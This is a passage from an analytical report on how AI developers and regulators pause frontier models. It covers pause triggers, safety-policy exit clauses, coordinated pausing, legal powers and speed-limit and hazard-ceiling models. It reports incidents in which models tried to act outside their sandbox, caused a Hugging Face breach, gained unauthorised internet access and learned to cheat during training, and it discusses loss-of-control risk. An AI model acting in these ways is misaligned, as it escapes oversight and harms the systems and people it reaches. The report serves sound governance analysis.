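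Research during the delay will recover part of the lost time. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every year. Six weeks of such progress would let a January training run match a November run that used about 8 percent more compute. If research moved three times as fast, the figure would be 27 percent. Moving researchers to safety work should reduce this effect, but Anthropic has not said how much it expects research to slow.

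Anthropic's delay before using new models in its own research is not a first step towards a general halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In the same essay, he announces the delay and asks for a law to limit the pace of AI development.

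### What set off each pause

The table lists the year's announced pauses by what triggered them. OpenAI's immediate shutdown after the Hugging Face breach and its two-week training pause are listed separately because the two stopped different work.

| Pause | What set it off | What stopped | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Incident: attempts to act outside its sandbox | Internal use | OpenAI reported how it had addressed the problems |
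| OpenAI's July shutdown | Incident: the Hugging Face breach | Frontier models running code or using the internet in research; all work with the model mainly responsible | Other research resumed case by case; OpenAI locked that model away |
| OpenAI's summer training pause | Incident: the same breach | RL on the latest models intended for deployment; the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
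| GPT-6 Astra | Capability threshold: possible Critical cyber capability | Internal work below the new security standard; parts of development and release | Rollout began after 27 days |
| Anthropic's summer halts | Incident: breaches during tests | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Incident: unauthorised internet access | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
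| GPT-6.1 Astra | Another test: poor alignment results | Public release | Cancelled |
| Anthropic's release hold | General judgment | General release of new advanced models | No end date announced |
| Anthropic's training delay | General judgment | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

Five of the nine pauses followed an incident, two followed a general judgment, one followed an alignment test, and one followed a capability threshold. If OpenAI's two responses to the Hugging Face breach are counted as one pause, four of eight followed an incident. The long-horizon model is a borderline case, because some of its behaviour was found in an internal evaluation. Classifying that pause as a response to a test rather than an incident would still leave only one pause that followed a capability threshold.

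The list probably leaves out some pauses that thresholds caused. A company that holds a model back for two weeks after a poor test result may never mention it, but a break-in at another company is hard to keep secret. Other developers may also have paused without announcing it. The count covers only what two companies chose or were obliged to disclose, so it can't show how often thresholds work.

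Even so, it exposes a gap in the rule. The buffer and overshoot calculations assume that danger comes from a rise in capability, but most of these pauses came after models had acted without authorisation. The model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was comparable in scale to Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level below Critical for cyber capability. OpenAI traces the breach partly to training that had rewarded some kinds of cheating. Such training can make a model more dangerous without a jump in capability, and a larger buffer on a capability test would not catch the change. The developer would also have to test the model's behaviour in an environment that can contain it.

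## How safety policies write the trigger and the ways out

Only one of the nine pauses announced in 2026 followed a dangerous-capability threshold. This may be partly because the companies' written policies seldom specify a test result that forces a pause, and because they give the developer several ways to end one.

A safety policy can include a withdrawal clause, which ends the use of a model already in service; a resumption condition, which ends a pause; and an exit clause, which releases the developer from its commitment to pause.

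### Triggers without pass marks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four capability thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
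- Organisations rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

None of the four policies sets a pass mark. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It gave up fixed tests in 2024, partly because its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. Its staff now weigh all the evidence and argue for a conclusion. If capability jumps and a model gets everything right on the old tests, they can bring in harder ones. But outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the time staff spend on the argument adds to the response lag.

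Small changes of wording can greatly change when such a trigger applies. In February 2026, Anthropic set the research threshold at a model that could make two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. In April, it redefined the threshold as double the pace it would expect without AI's help. Since July, the pace must also be double the fastest pace that Anthropic observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.

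Suppose the fastest earlier pace was 10 points a year, progress without AI would since have slowed to 6, and the actual pace is 13. The threshold would be 12 points a year under the April wording and 20 under the July wording, so Anthropic would have crossed only the first. Anthropic made the change because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady overall pace is not a sign of that. This is a sound reason, but a pace of 13 points a year uses up a buffer equally fast under either definition.

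METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled with help from AI, so the company may already be close to this threshold. METR's estimate doesn't settle the question because it concerns well-specified tasks, according to the Associated Press, while Anthropic's definition covers AI capabilities in general, uses a different baseline, and requires that further acceleration seem likely. Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been met.

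OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds below them. The table compares the main clauses.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a crossing | Judgment against four written thresholds | Judgment against High and Critical levels | Judgment against critical capability levels |
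| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What must wait | Development and deployment, but only in two competitive situations | Release at High; further development at Critical | Release; for advanced AI research ability, also large-scale internal use |
| What ends the wait | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or protections that match rivals' | Safeguards that the company judges sufficient | A safety case that the company approves |
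| What can loosen the promise | Loss of a significant lead | A rival's release without comparable safeguards | Other developers' failure to adopt similar protocols |

OpenAI promised that at the Critical level it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company could therefore write the standard after reaching the level that required it. It announced Astra's Critical rating and its own approval of the safeguards at the same time.

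### Who makes the decision

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether development and deployment go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. They need approval from both bodies only if their case depends heavily on the marginal risk argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create.

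Outsiders have less influence. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the research threshold and its public version omits important information. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days but can act without waiting for their comments. At least 200 employees see the full report and can object to it. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not judge whether its decisions were right.

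The board can also change the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the company revised the policy about every five weeks. Most of the revisions were small, but the power to amend is in effect a general exit clause, because a developer that finds a model far above a threshold can redefine the threshold instead of obeying it.

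On 19 October, Anthropic revised its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as firm commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company now plans a separate framework on the speed of development, because rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough.

### Withdrawing a model already in use

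Under the May 2025 version of its safety policy, Anthropic would try interim measures if a deployed model turned out to need stronger safeguards. If these did not reduce the risk enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If it could not protect the weights, it would delete them. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do case by case.

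A replacement clause works well when capability grows gradually, because customers lose little by returning to a model that is 3 points worse. After a 25-point jump they lose much more, and many may have built products that the older model cannot support. A larger jump therefore makes withdrawal more disruptive as well as increasing the danger, which is another reason to catch it at a gate, before anyone depends on the new model.

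### What ends a pause

Anthropic will decide for itself when to end both of the pauses it announced in November. The training delay depends on whether the company is satisfied with its progress on safety. The release hold will last until Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which flag dangerous requests, have improved, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile repost and a weak source for the terms of the hold. The repost doesn't specify how much the classifiers must improve.

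Anthropic has set itself more precise targets elsewhere. In February it decided to build an internal method for finding ways past its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such bypasses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that it ran against its biological weapons filters from April to September. Because the target measures only how well Anthropic finds bypasses, a resumption condition based on it would also need something such as a limit on the number that the system still finds.

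Even a precise condition for resuming deployment can be too weak if the developer wrote it for one threshold and the model jumps well past that threshold. For its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends protections that stop individuals and small teams, along with precautions against opportunistic theft. For the higher one, it recommends protections that hold against well-funded groups, probably with security near the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. If a model jumped past both thresholds at once, a developer could install the protections for the lower one, meet its condition and resume deployment without protecting against the more serious danger.

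In the running example, suppose a developer has a 10-point buffer and resumes deployment once better safeguards have raised the danger level by another 10 points. The buffer and the new safeguards together cover any model up to 20 points above the trigger. Of the jumps that cross the trigger, 1.8 percent end higher than that if jumps are exponential and average 5 points, and 20 percent do with the heavy-tailed jumps used earlier. In those cases the developer meets its condition for resuming but redeploys a model above the raised danger level.

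A better condition would require safeguards that are adequate for the model's capability as measured on the day of resumption, including any gains made during the pause. This could make some pauses much longer than those completed in 2026, which lasted days or weeks. If safeguards raise the danger level by 16 points a year, a model that scores 10 points above it must wait seven and a half months before its safeguards are just adequate, and 15 months before it has a 10-point buffer again.

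### From the 2023 promise to version 3.0

Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

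When Anthropic made the commitment in 2023, it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments. From 2024, it could also lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and created a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

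On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. It added that ruling out with confidence that the model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained the threshold with version 3.0.

The timing suggests that Anthropic may have moved the trigger because a model was about to reach it. But it is also legitimate to revise a policy when a test no longer gives clear results, and the dates alone can't show which reason mattered more.

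In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the strongest protections against each danger to the industry recommendations. One of these is that developers of the most capable models make a strong argument that even a team backed by a major government could not use the model or its stolen weights to become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to wait until it can make that argument.

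### When Anthropic would still have to delay

The required delays apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those past the research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
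| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that its own risk is contained, and Anthropic has strong evidence of this | Delay as needed until its protections match or exceed theirs |
| At least one such rival lacks strong protections, and Anthropic has no clear lead | No required delay |
| A rival has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
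| Its model is not highly capable | No required delay |

A jump in weapons knowledge alone would therefore not require Anthropic to delay anything. The company still promises to maintain its existing protections, and it would strongly consider a pause in cases that the table doesn't cover. It clarified in April that it can pause whenever it sees fit, and it did so more than once later in the year, but having the option to pause doesn't put a limit on risk.

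The two situations that do require a delay may seldom arise. One requires clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, which would be unusual with the leading American companies so close together. The other requires strong evidence that every relevant rival has strong protections. If there are four such rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of having them, the chance that all four do is 41 percent, and Anthropic would also have to know it. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgment.

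The first commitment also ends when the developer loses its lead, which can matter a great deal after a large jump. Suppose the developer and its rivals are all 5 points below the trigger when a new training method raises the developer's model by 25 points. With a 10-point buffer, the model is then 10 points above the danger level, and safeguards that gain 16 points a year need seven and a half months to catch up.

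If the rivals gain 15 points a year and never learn the new method, the lead lasts 20 months and the commitment holds long enough. But new methods tend to spread. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. If the rivals caught up that quickly, the commitment would lapse while the model was still almost 5 points above the danger level.

### The argument over pausing alone

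Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and others continue, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. In February it conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on how much a careful developer can change a careless rival's behavior by continuing. In an invented example, the rival's model creates a hazard of 1 percent a month, and the careful developer's model would add 0.2 percentage points. The total is 1 percent if the careful developer pauses and 1.2 percent if it continues without changing the rival's behavior. If it could persuade the rival to cut its hazard by a third, the total would fall to about 0.87 percent. Continuing is safer than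 pausing only if the rival cuts its hazard by more than 20 percent.

The case for continuing therefore depends on influence, and Amodei believes Anthropic has a lot of it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. The evidence is his own account, and a company's interest in a practice does not show that the hazard has fallen.

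Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. If he is right, the careful developer's influence could raise the rival's hazard. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would notice if it could no longer build AI safely, and would then stop. This objection matters most after a jump, because the company would have to reach that conclusion quickly, about a model it hardly knew, and stopping would mean giving up the lead it had just gained from that model.

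The added hazard also grows with the number of careful developers who reason this way. In the example, one adds only 0.2 percentage points to the careless rival's 1 percent, but five would add a full point, doubling the total to 2 percent.

However, pausing alone can hurt a company. Amodei describes delays in releasing models as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody, and in version 3.0 Anthropic is at least open about what it will not guarantee. But GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on policies of this kind, so a weaker policy at Anthropic could make it easier for other companies to offer less and for legislators to accept less.

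### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

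The argument for this clause is that withholding a dangerous ability prevents less harm once it is freely available elsewhere, and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The public acknowledgement is a strength because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the clause and could dispute its reasons.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival still allows large cuts in safeguards. If a rival's filters stop half of all harmful requests, OpenAI could reduce the share its own filters stop from 99 percent to 60 percent and remain more protective, while letting through 40 times as many. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but it can also fail when several companies apply it in turn. If five companies each raise overall risk by 4 percent, none may consider its own increase meaningful, but together they raise the risk by 22 percent.

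OpenAI cannot use the clause right after a jump of its own, because no rival has a comparable system to release. It can use the clause once a rival catches up, which is about when Anthropic's exit also becomes available, whether or not the safeguards are adequate for the new capabilities.

### How the policies compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment that objected to halting only at the Critical level, graded the published policies of twelve companies. Its 65 criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

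One of the most common gaps was the lack of a capability threshold for pausing development. A company with a low score has left things out of its document, but it would not necessarily act badly. The assessment also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's score does not describe its current policy.

Magic, a small company that builds AI for programming, commits in an unusually definite clause to halt further model development if its models exceed set scores on coding benchmarks before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities. The trigger is a cheap public test that anyone can repeat, and it works even if nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous, which is a considerable advantage after a jump in capability. But the clause requires only that the dangerous-capability tests be ready before development resumes. What happens next depends on the results and on Magic's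 separate promise to delay or pause development in the worst case, until it has mitigated or contained the danger.

Even companies with detailed policies can treat similar models differently. Anterola and colleagues found in July 2026 that GPT-5.5 had triggered OpenAI's cyber safeguards, while Claude Mythos Preview had met no formal cyber threshold at Anthropic. Yet Mythos completed the simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Mythos's lead might be luck, because if the two models were equally good and had eight successes between them, Mythos would have at least six of the eight about 8 percent of the time. But the results give no reason to think Mythos was the weaker attacker.

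None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks. The company still held Mythos Preview back from the general public because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker. It made that decision on its own judgment rather than under a threshold, so there was no set condition for ending the hold. Outsiders also had no written standard for judging the June release of a model of the same class.

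### Pausing together

Coordinated pausing, which Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, is an answer to the problem of careless rivals. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
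5. Each developer resumes only once it meets set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise pauses across developers. Developers could take part voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement. They could also hire the same auditor and all pause if any one model failed its tests. A law could also require the tests and the pauses.

Coordinated pausing removes the main reason for an exit clause, because a developer that pauses no longer loses its lead to the others. One failed test at any company starts the pause, whereas Anthropic's promise to match rivals with strong protections takes effect only once Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them. If every company made the same promise and waited for evidence about the rest, none might ever have to act.

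After a jump, the notice to other developers may be the most valuable part. If a new training method has taken one company's model past the danger level, rivals who are about to try the same method can test more often or stop before their own models reach it. The notice could also do harm by revealing that the method works. It would be safer to describe the dangerous ability and say as little as possible about how the model acquired it.

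Competition law is one obstacle to a joint pause, since regulators may object when rival companies agree to keep products off the market. Another is verification, which would be demanding. Fudan University summarises a report that favours a simultaneous pause by well-resourced laboratories in several countries, under the same conditions and with effective verification. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Zvi says the companies have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets. They would presumably give a rival in another country less access.

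### Who can order a halt

The European Union has the strongest legal power over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

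These powers mainly concern models on the European market, so they would be a poor fit for a research model that a company never meant to release, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. They may also be slow to use. If the evaluation and the discussions with the provider took three months, and the model had the 1 percent monthly chance of catastrophe used in the earlier examples, the chance of catastrophe before the order would be about 3 percent.

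China's 2023 rules on generative AI allow the authorities to suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. This power too applies to services offered to the public, and a breach of the rules triggers it rather than a capability.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no agency a general power to take a dangerous model out of use, but it could give a company's own pause clause some legal force if the clause is in its published framework.

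Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. Zvi objects that the company has one document for the law and another that it actually means. The separation lets Anthropic promise more in its own policy than it would risk in court, but it also means that breaking this voluntary policy may carry no penalty under SB 53.

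## Rules that limit the size or speed of each step

A government order to withdraw a model comes after the model has turned out to be dangerous. Other rules are meant to keep each advance small enough that capability cannot pass the danger level before the next check.

In the running example, the buffer is 10 points. Suppose capability could never rise by more than 8 points between two checks, or by more than 2 during the response. If capability were just below the trigger level at one check, it would be at most 8 points above that level at the next, and the response would end before capability passed the danger level. The developer could make the never-exceed claim without knowing anything else about jumps.

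Nobody can set a model's capability gain in advance, because developers find out how capable a model is by training and testing it. If a rule limits gains to 8 points and a new model gains 12, the rule can only affect what the developer does with that model. The developer can still keep it from the public, but the weights exist and someone could steal them.

Regulators can limit compute or time in advance, but they don't know how much capability a developer will get from either. A rule that let developers double their compute at each step, for example, would have allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11.8-point gain on Epoch's index, which took only about a fifth more compute.

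Limiting the number of new methods per step deals with jumps more directly. Suppose a model is 10 points below the danger level, and its developer has two new training methods, each with an exponentially distributed gain that averages 5 points. If the developer adds both at once, the model has a 41 percent chance of passing the danger level. If the developer adds one, tests the model, and improves its safeguards until the danger level is 10 points away again before adding the other, the total chance of passing it over the two steps is 25 percent. Separate steps prevent the gains from adding together between tests, but they don't make any single jump smaller.

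### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a regulator should limit a technology when nobody yet knows whether it is harmful. In the model, a firm decides how far to scale the technology up. It can learn about harm by scaling up, because larger-scale use reveals more, and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up is risky because the firm can't scale back down, and waiting delays any benefits. The firm bears less of the harm than society does, or captures more of the gains, so it tends to move too fast.

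A limit can help, as in this invented example. A technology has a 5 percent chance of being harmful. Each installed unit gives society 1 of benefit a year if the technology is beneficial and does 10 of harm a year if it is harmful, for an expected value of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 a year. The firm can install up to 10 units, can never remove them, and will learn after one year whether the technology is harmful. Over two years, the expected value to society is 9.0 if the firm installs all 10 at once and 9.5 if it waits a year and installs them only if they are safe. A firm that gets all the benefit but bears half the harm expects 14.0 from installing them at once and 9.5 from waiting, so it will wait only if required to. The best limit is zero units in the first year, then 10 if the technology is beneficial and zero if it is harmful.

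An adaptive speed limit likewise caps the scale of the technology in each period and lets the firm choose any scale below the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and changes the cap as evidence arrives.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this policy gives society the best possible worst-case result, whatever extra information the firm has and however skewed its incentives are in the direction described. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no policy can do better than the regulator's own choice. A firm that knows more stays below the cap only if it sees some value in caution, and society benefits from that caution too.

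The second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, then among policies with this worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, whatever the firm had done. This is attractive given how often Anthropic has revised its own policy. But the theorem assumes a regulator that acts for society, and a company that writes its own limit may have other reasons to change it.

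The theorems allow the regulator's estimate of the danger to jump from one period to the next, and the limit then stops further growth. But the technology itself cannot jump past the limit, because the firm chooses its exact level in each period. The model therefore excludes a developer that aims for a gain of 8 points and gets 25. It also assumes that society's gain or loss changes smoothly with the level, whether the technology is harmful or beneficial. An extension lets a harmful technology become beneficial over time, as might happen through safety research, but not the reverse.

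The guarantee also depends on what the regulator knows. If the regulator is poorly informed, the best worst case it can secure may still include a high chance of catastrophe.

### A hazard ceiling and a deadline

A hazard ceiling directly caps the monthly hazard of catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan asks when a regulator can promise both such a ceiling and a deadline. The deadline requires that no capability milestone arrive more than a set number of months late, and it represents the lead over a rival.

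The model follows one laboratory from an AI that fully automates software engineering, where capability F is 0, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, where F is 1. At any moment,

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × exp(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard of the current model, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge that the laboratory builds through research. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard, and knowledge gained from early models also lowers the hazard of later ones.

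Most of the numbers in Gan's scenario come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and are judgments rather than measurements. At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The scenario caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The deadline allows a 12-month delay, so development can last up to 30 months.

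Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so the laboratory must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all its compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. The reduction would still fit within 30 months if safety research were only 0.57 times as productive as assumed. If it is less productive than that, no rule can bring the hazard down to the ceiling within 30 months.

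The 2.9-month figure is particularly uncertain because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard or how much extra compute would speed up that research. The AI Futures Project judged that requiring companies to show outside assessors that their systems were safe enough would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats this requirement as a 12-month pause at the start. For the pause to reduce the risk that much, a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan then assumes that putting all compute into safety research would make it 2.7 times as fast.

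To keep both promises, the laboratory could spend the first 12 months on safety research alone and then repeat the full-speed path a year late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then the laboratory has four times as much. It can repeat the path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. This plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. At the assumed productivity, it would be 2 percent, compared with 75 percent for full speed.

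Achieving this safety would leave customers without service for 30 months. Over five years, they would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received. If a regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of initial research would reduce that loss to 4.1 percent but leave an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

Many people would also dispute the 75 percent. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting figure reduces the risk under every rule but doesn't change the productivity the plan needs, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

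A monthly ceiling on hazard only loosely limits the total risk over the whole course of development. If the hazard stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. A developer that had promised to keep the total below 5 percent would reach that limit in about one month. Gan's plan has a much lower total risk because its hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the path. A budget for total hazard, which Gan mentions as an alternative, would limit the probability of catastrophe directly.

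### Why a late pause cannot repair an earlier violation

Gan also works out when a single pause keeps both promises, if the laboratory afterward repeats the rest of its full-speed path. The pause must meet three conditions:

1. The hazard has stayed below the ceiling up to the day the pause begins.
2. The model in use on that day is itself below the ceiling, since its state hazard continues during the pause.
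3. The pause is long enough for the new knowledge to keep every later model below the ceiling, and no longer than the deadline allows.

The ceiling applies to each month separately. At full speed, the scenario's hazard exceeds it after 13.1 months, and safety research in month 16 can't reduce the danger people faced in month 14.

A late pause also reduces risk less. The value of one more month of pausing is the knowledge gained multiplied by the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of waiting. At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. After month 15.9 it is negative, because the model in use is already dangerous and little of the path is left to make safer. But three quarters of the full-speed hazard comes in the last three months. A developer that waits for clear signs of danger may make things worse by pausing with the model still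 in use.

A later pause can be safer. If safety research tripled in productivity as models improved, and half of the early knowledge became obsolete along the way, the safest time to start a 12-month pause would be month 9.2. If the laboratory paused immediately and then returned to its usual small share of safety research, the pause would have to last more than 17 months to stay within the scenario's ceiling, but the deadline allows only 12.

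These results assume that capability follows a smooth path, which the laboratory can slow at any moment. The unprotected state hazard rises about 1,200-fold over the whole path, so it doubles, on average, with each tenth of the capability range. If an AI model's state hazard is at the ceiling when capability jumps by three tenths of the range, the hazard rises about eightfold at that average rate. The laboratory then needs nine months with all its compute in safety research to halve the hazard three more times and get back to the ceiling. Stopping development would not help, because the danger now comes from the AI model already in use, and the laboratory in Gan's model never goes back to a weaker one.

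### Limits on how companies use compute

According to Gan, the AI Futures Project lists four ways to pace a leading company:

- Pause improvements for a time and use all compute to serve customers.
- Require minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent, which leaves at most 5 percent for building stronger models.
- Let companies use only older models for AI research, for example those at least nine months old.
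- Cap each company's existential risk, for example at 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

Enforcing the risk cap requires estimating the hazard. Inspectors could enforce the other three more easily by checking how a company uses its compute or which models its researchers use, although safety research can be hard to tell apart from capabilities research.

Under a rule on compute shares, the risk depends on how well safety research works, but the dates when capability arrives do not. Under a hazard ceiling, the length of the delay varies instead. The ceiling in the scenario causes a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

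If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger because the laboratory keeps each dangerous model in use for longer. Gan adjusts each rule to cause a full year of delay. With useless safety research, minimum compute shares then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and the rule on older models raises it by 16.8.

An early 12-month pause would still lower the chance by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster when it resumes. But this estimate assumes that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. A laboratory that resumes with four times the compute may gain much more capability between two checks than before, which would make a breach more likely under a threshold rule.

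### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called on companies to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes the checkpoints he had in mind. When a model reached a set capability, the company would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it.

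His November essay outlines a five-part law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The other two parts limit the pace of development.

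One proposed rule is a waiting period: for the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from building generation after generation of successors without human involvement.

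The other is a set of capability thresholds. An agency would block the training or deployment of models above each threshold unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he doesn't propose values for the thresholds. Each threshold is in effect a legal version of the trigger level, and a model's capability could jump past it in the same way.

Anthropic's 14-day trial is a shorter version of the waiting period and applies to each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. In a passage reproduced in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Amodei says that even this delay prevents the tightest form of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts work on the next. The delay also gives human researchers more time to study a model before it contributes to its successor.

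A waiting period limits the number of generations per year but not the gain from each. In an invented example, each new generation takes 60 days to develop, plus the full waiting period. The gain from each generation is exponentially distributed with an average of 5 points, so 13.5 percent of generations gain more than 10 points, however long the wait is.

| Waiting period | Generations a year | Chance of a gain above 10 points within a year | Chance within ten generations |
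|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 59% | 77% |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 51% | 77% |
| 75 days | 2.7 | 33% | 77% |

The wait postpones large jumps without making them less likely in each generation. The extra time reduces the risk only if the developer uses it to test the new model or improve its safeguards. If researchers keep collecting new methods during the wait and then add them all at once, the next generation could gain more capability than it would have without a wait.

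The rule also covers only one use of the model, so customers and staff in other departments could use it from the first day unless another rule stopped them. A company could also release a series of small improvements, none significant enough to trigger the rule, although this would at least keep each step small.

### Too little delay or too much

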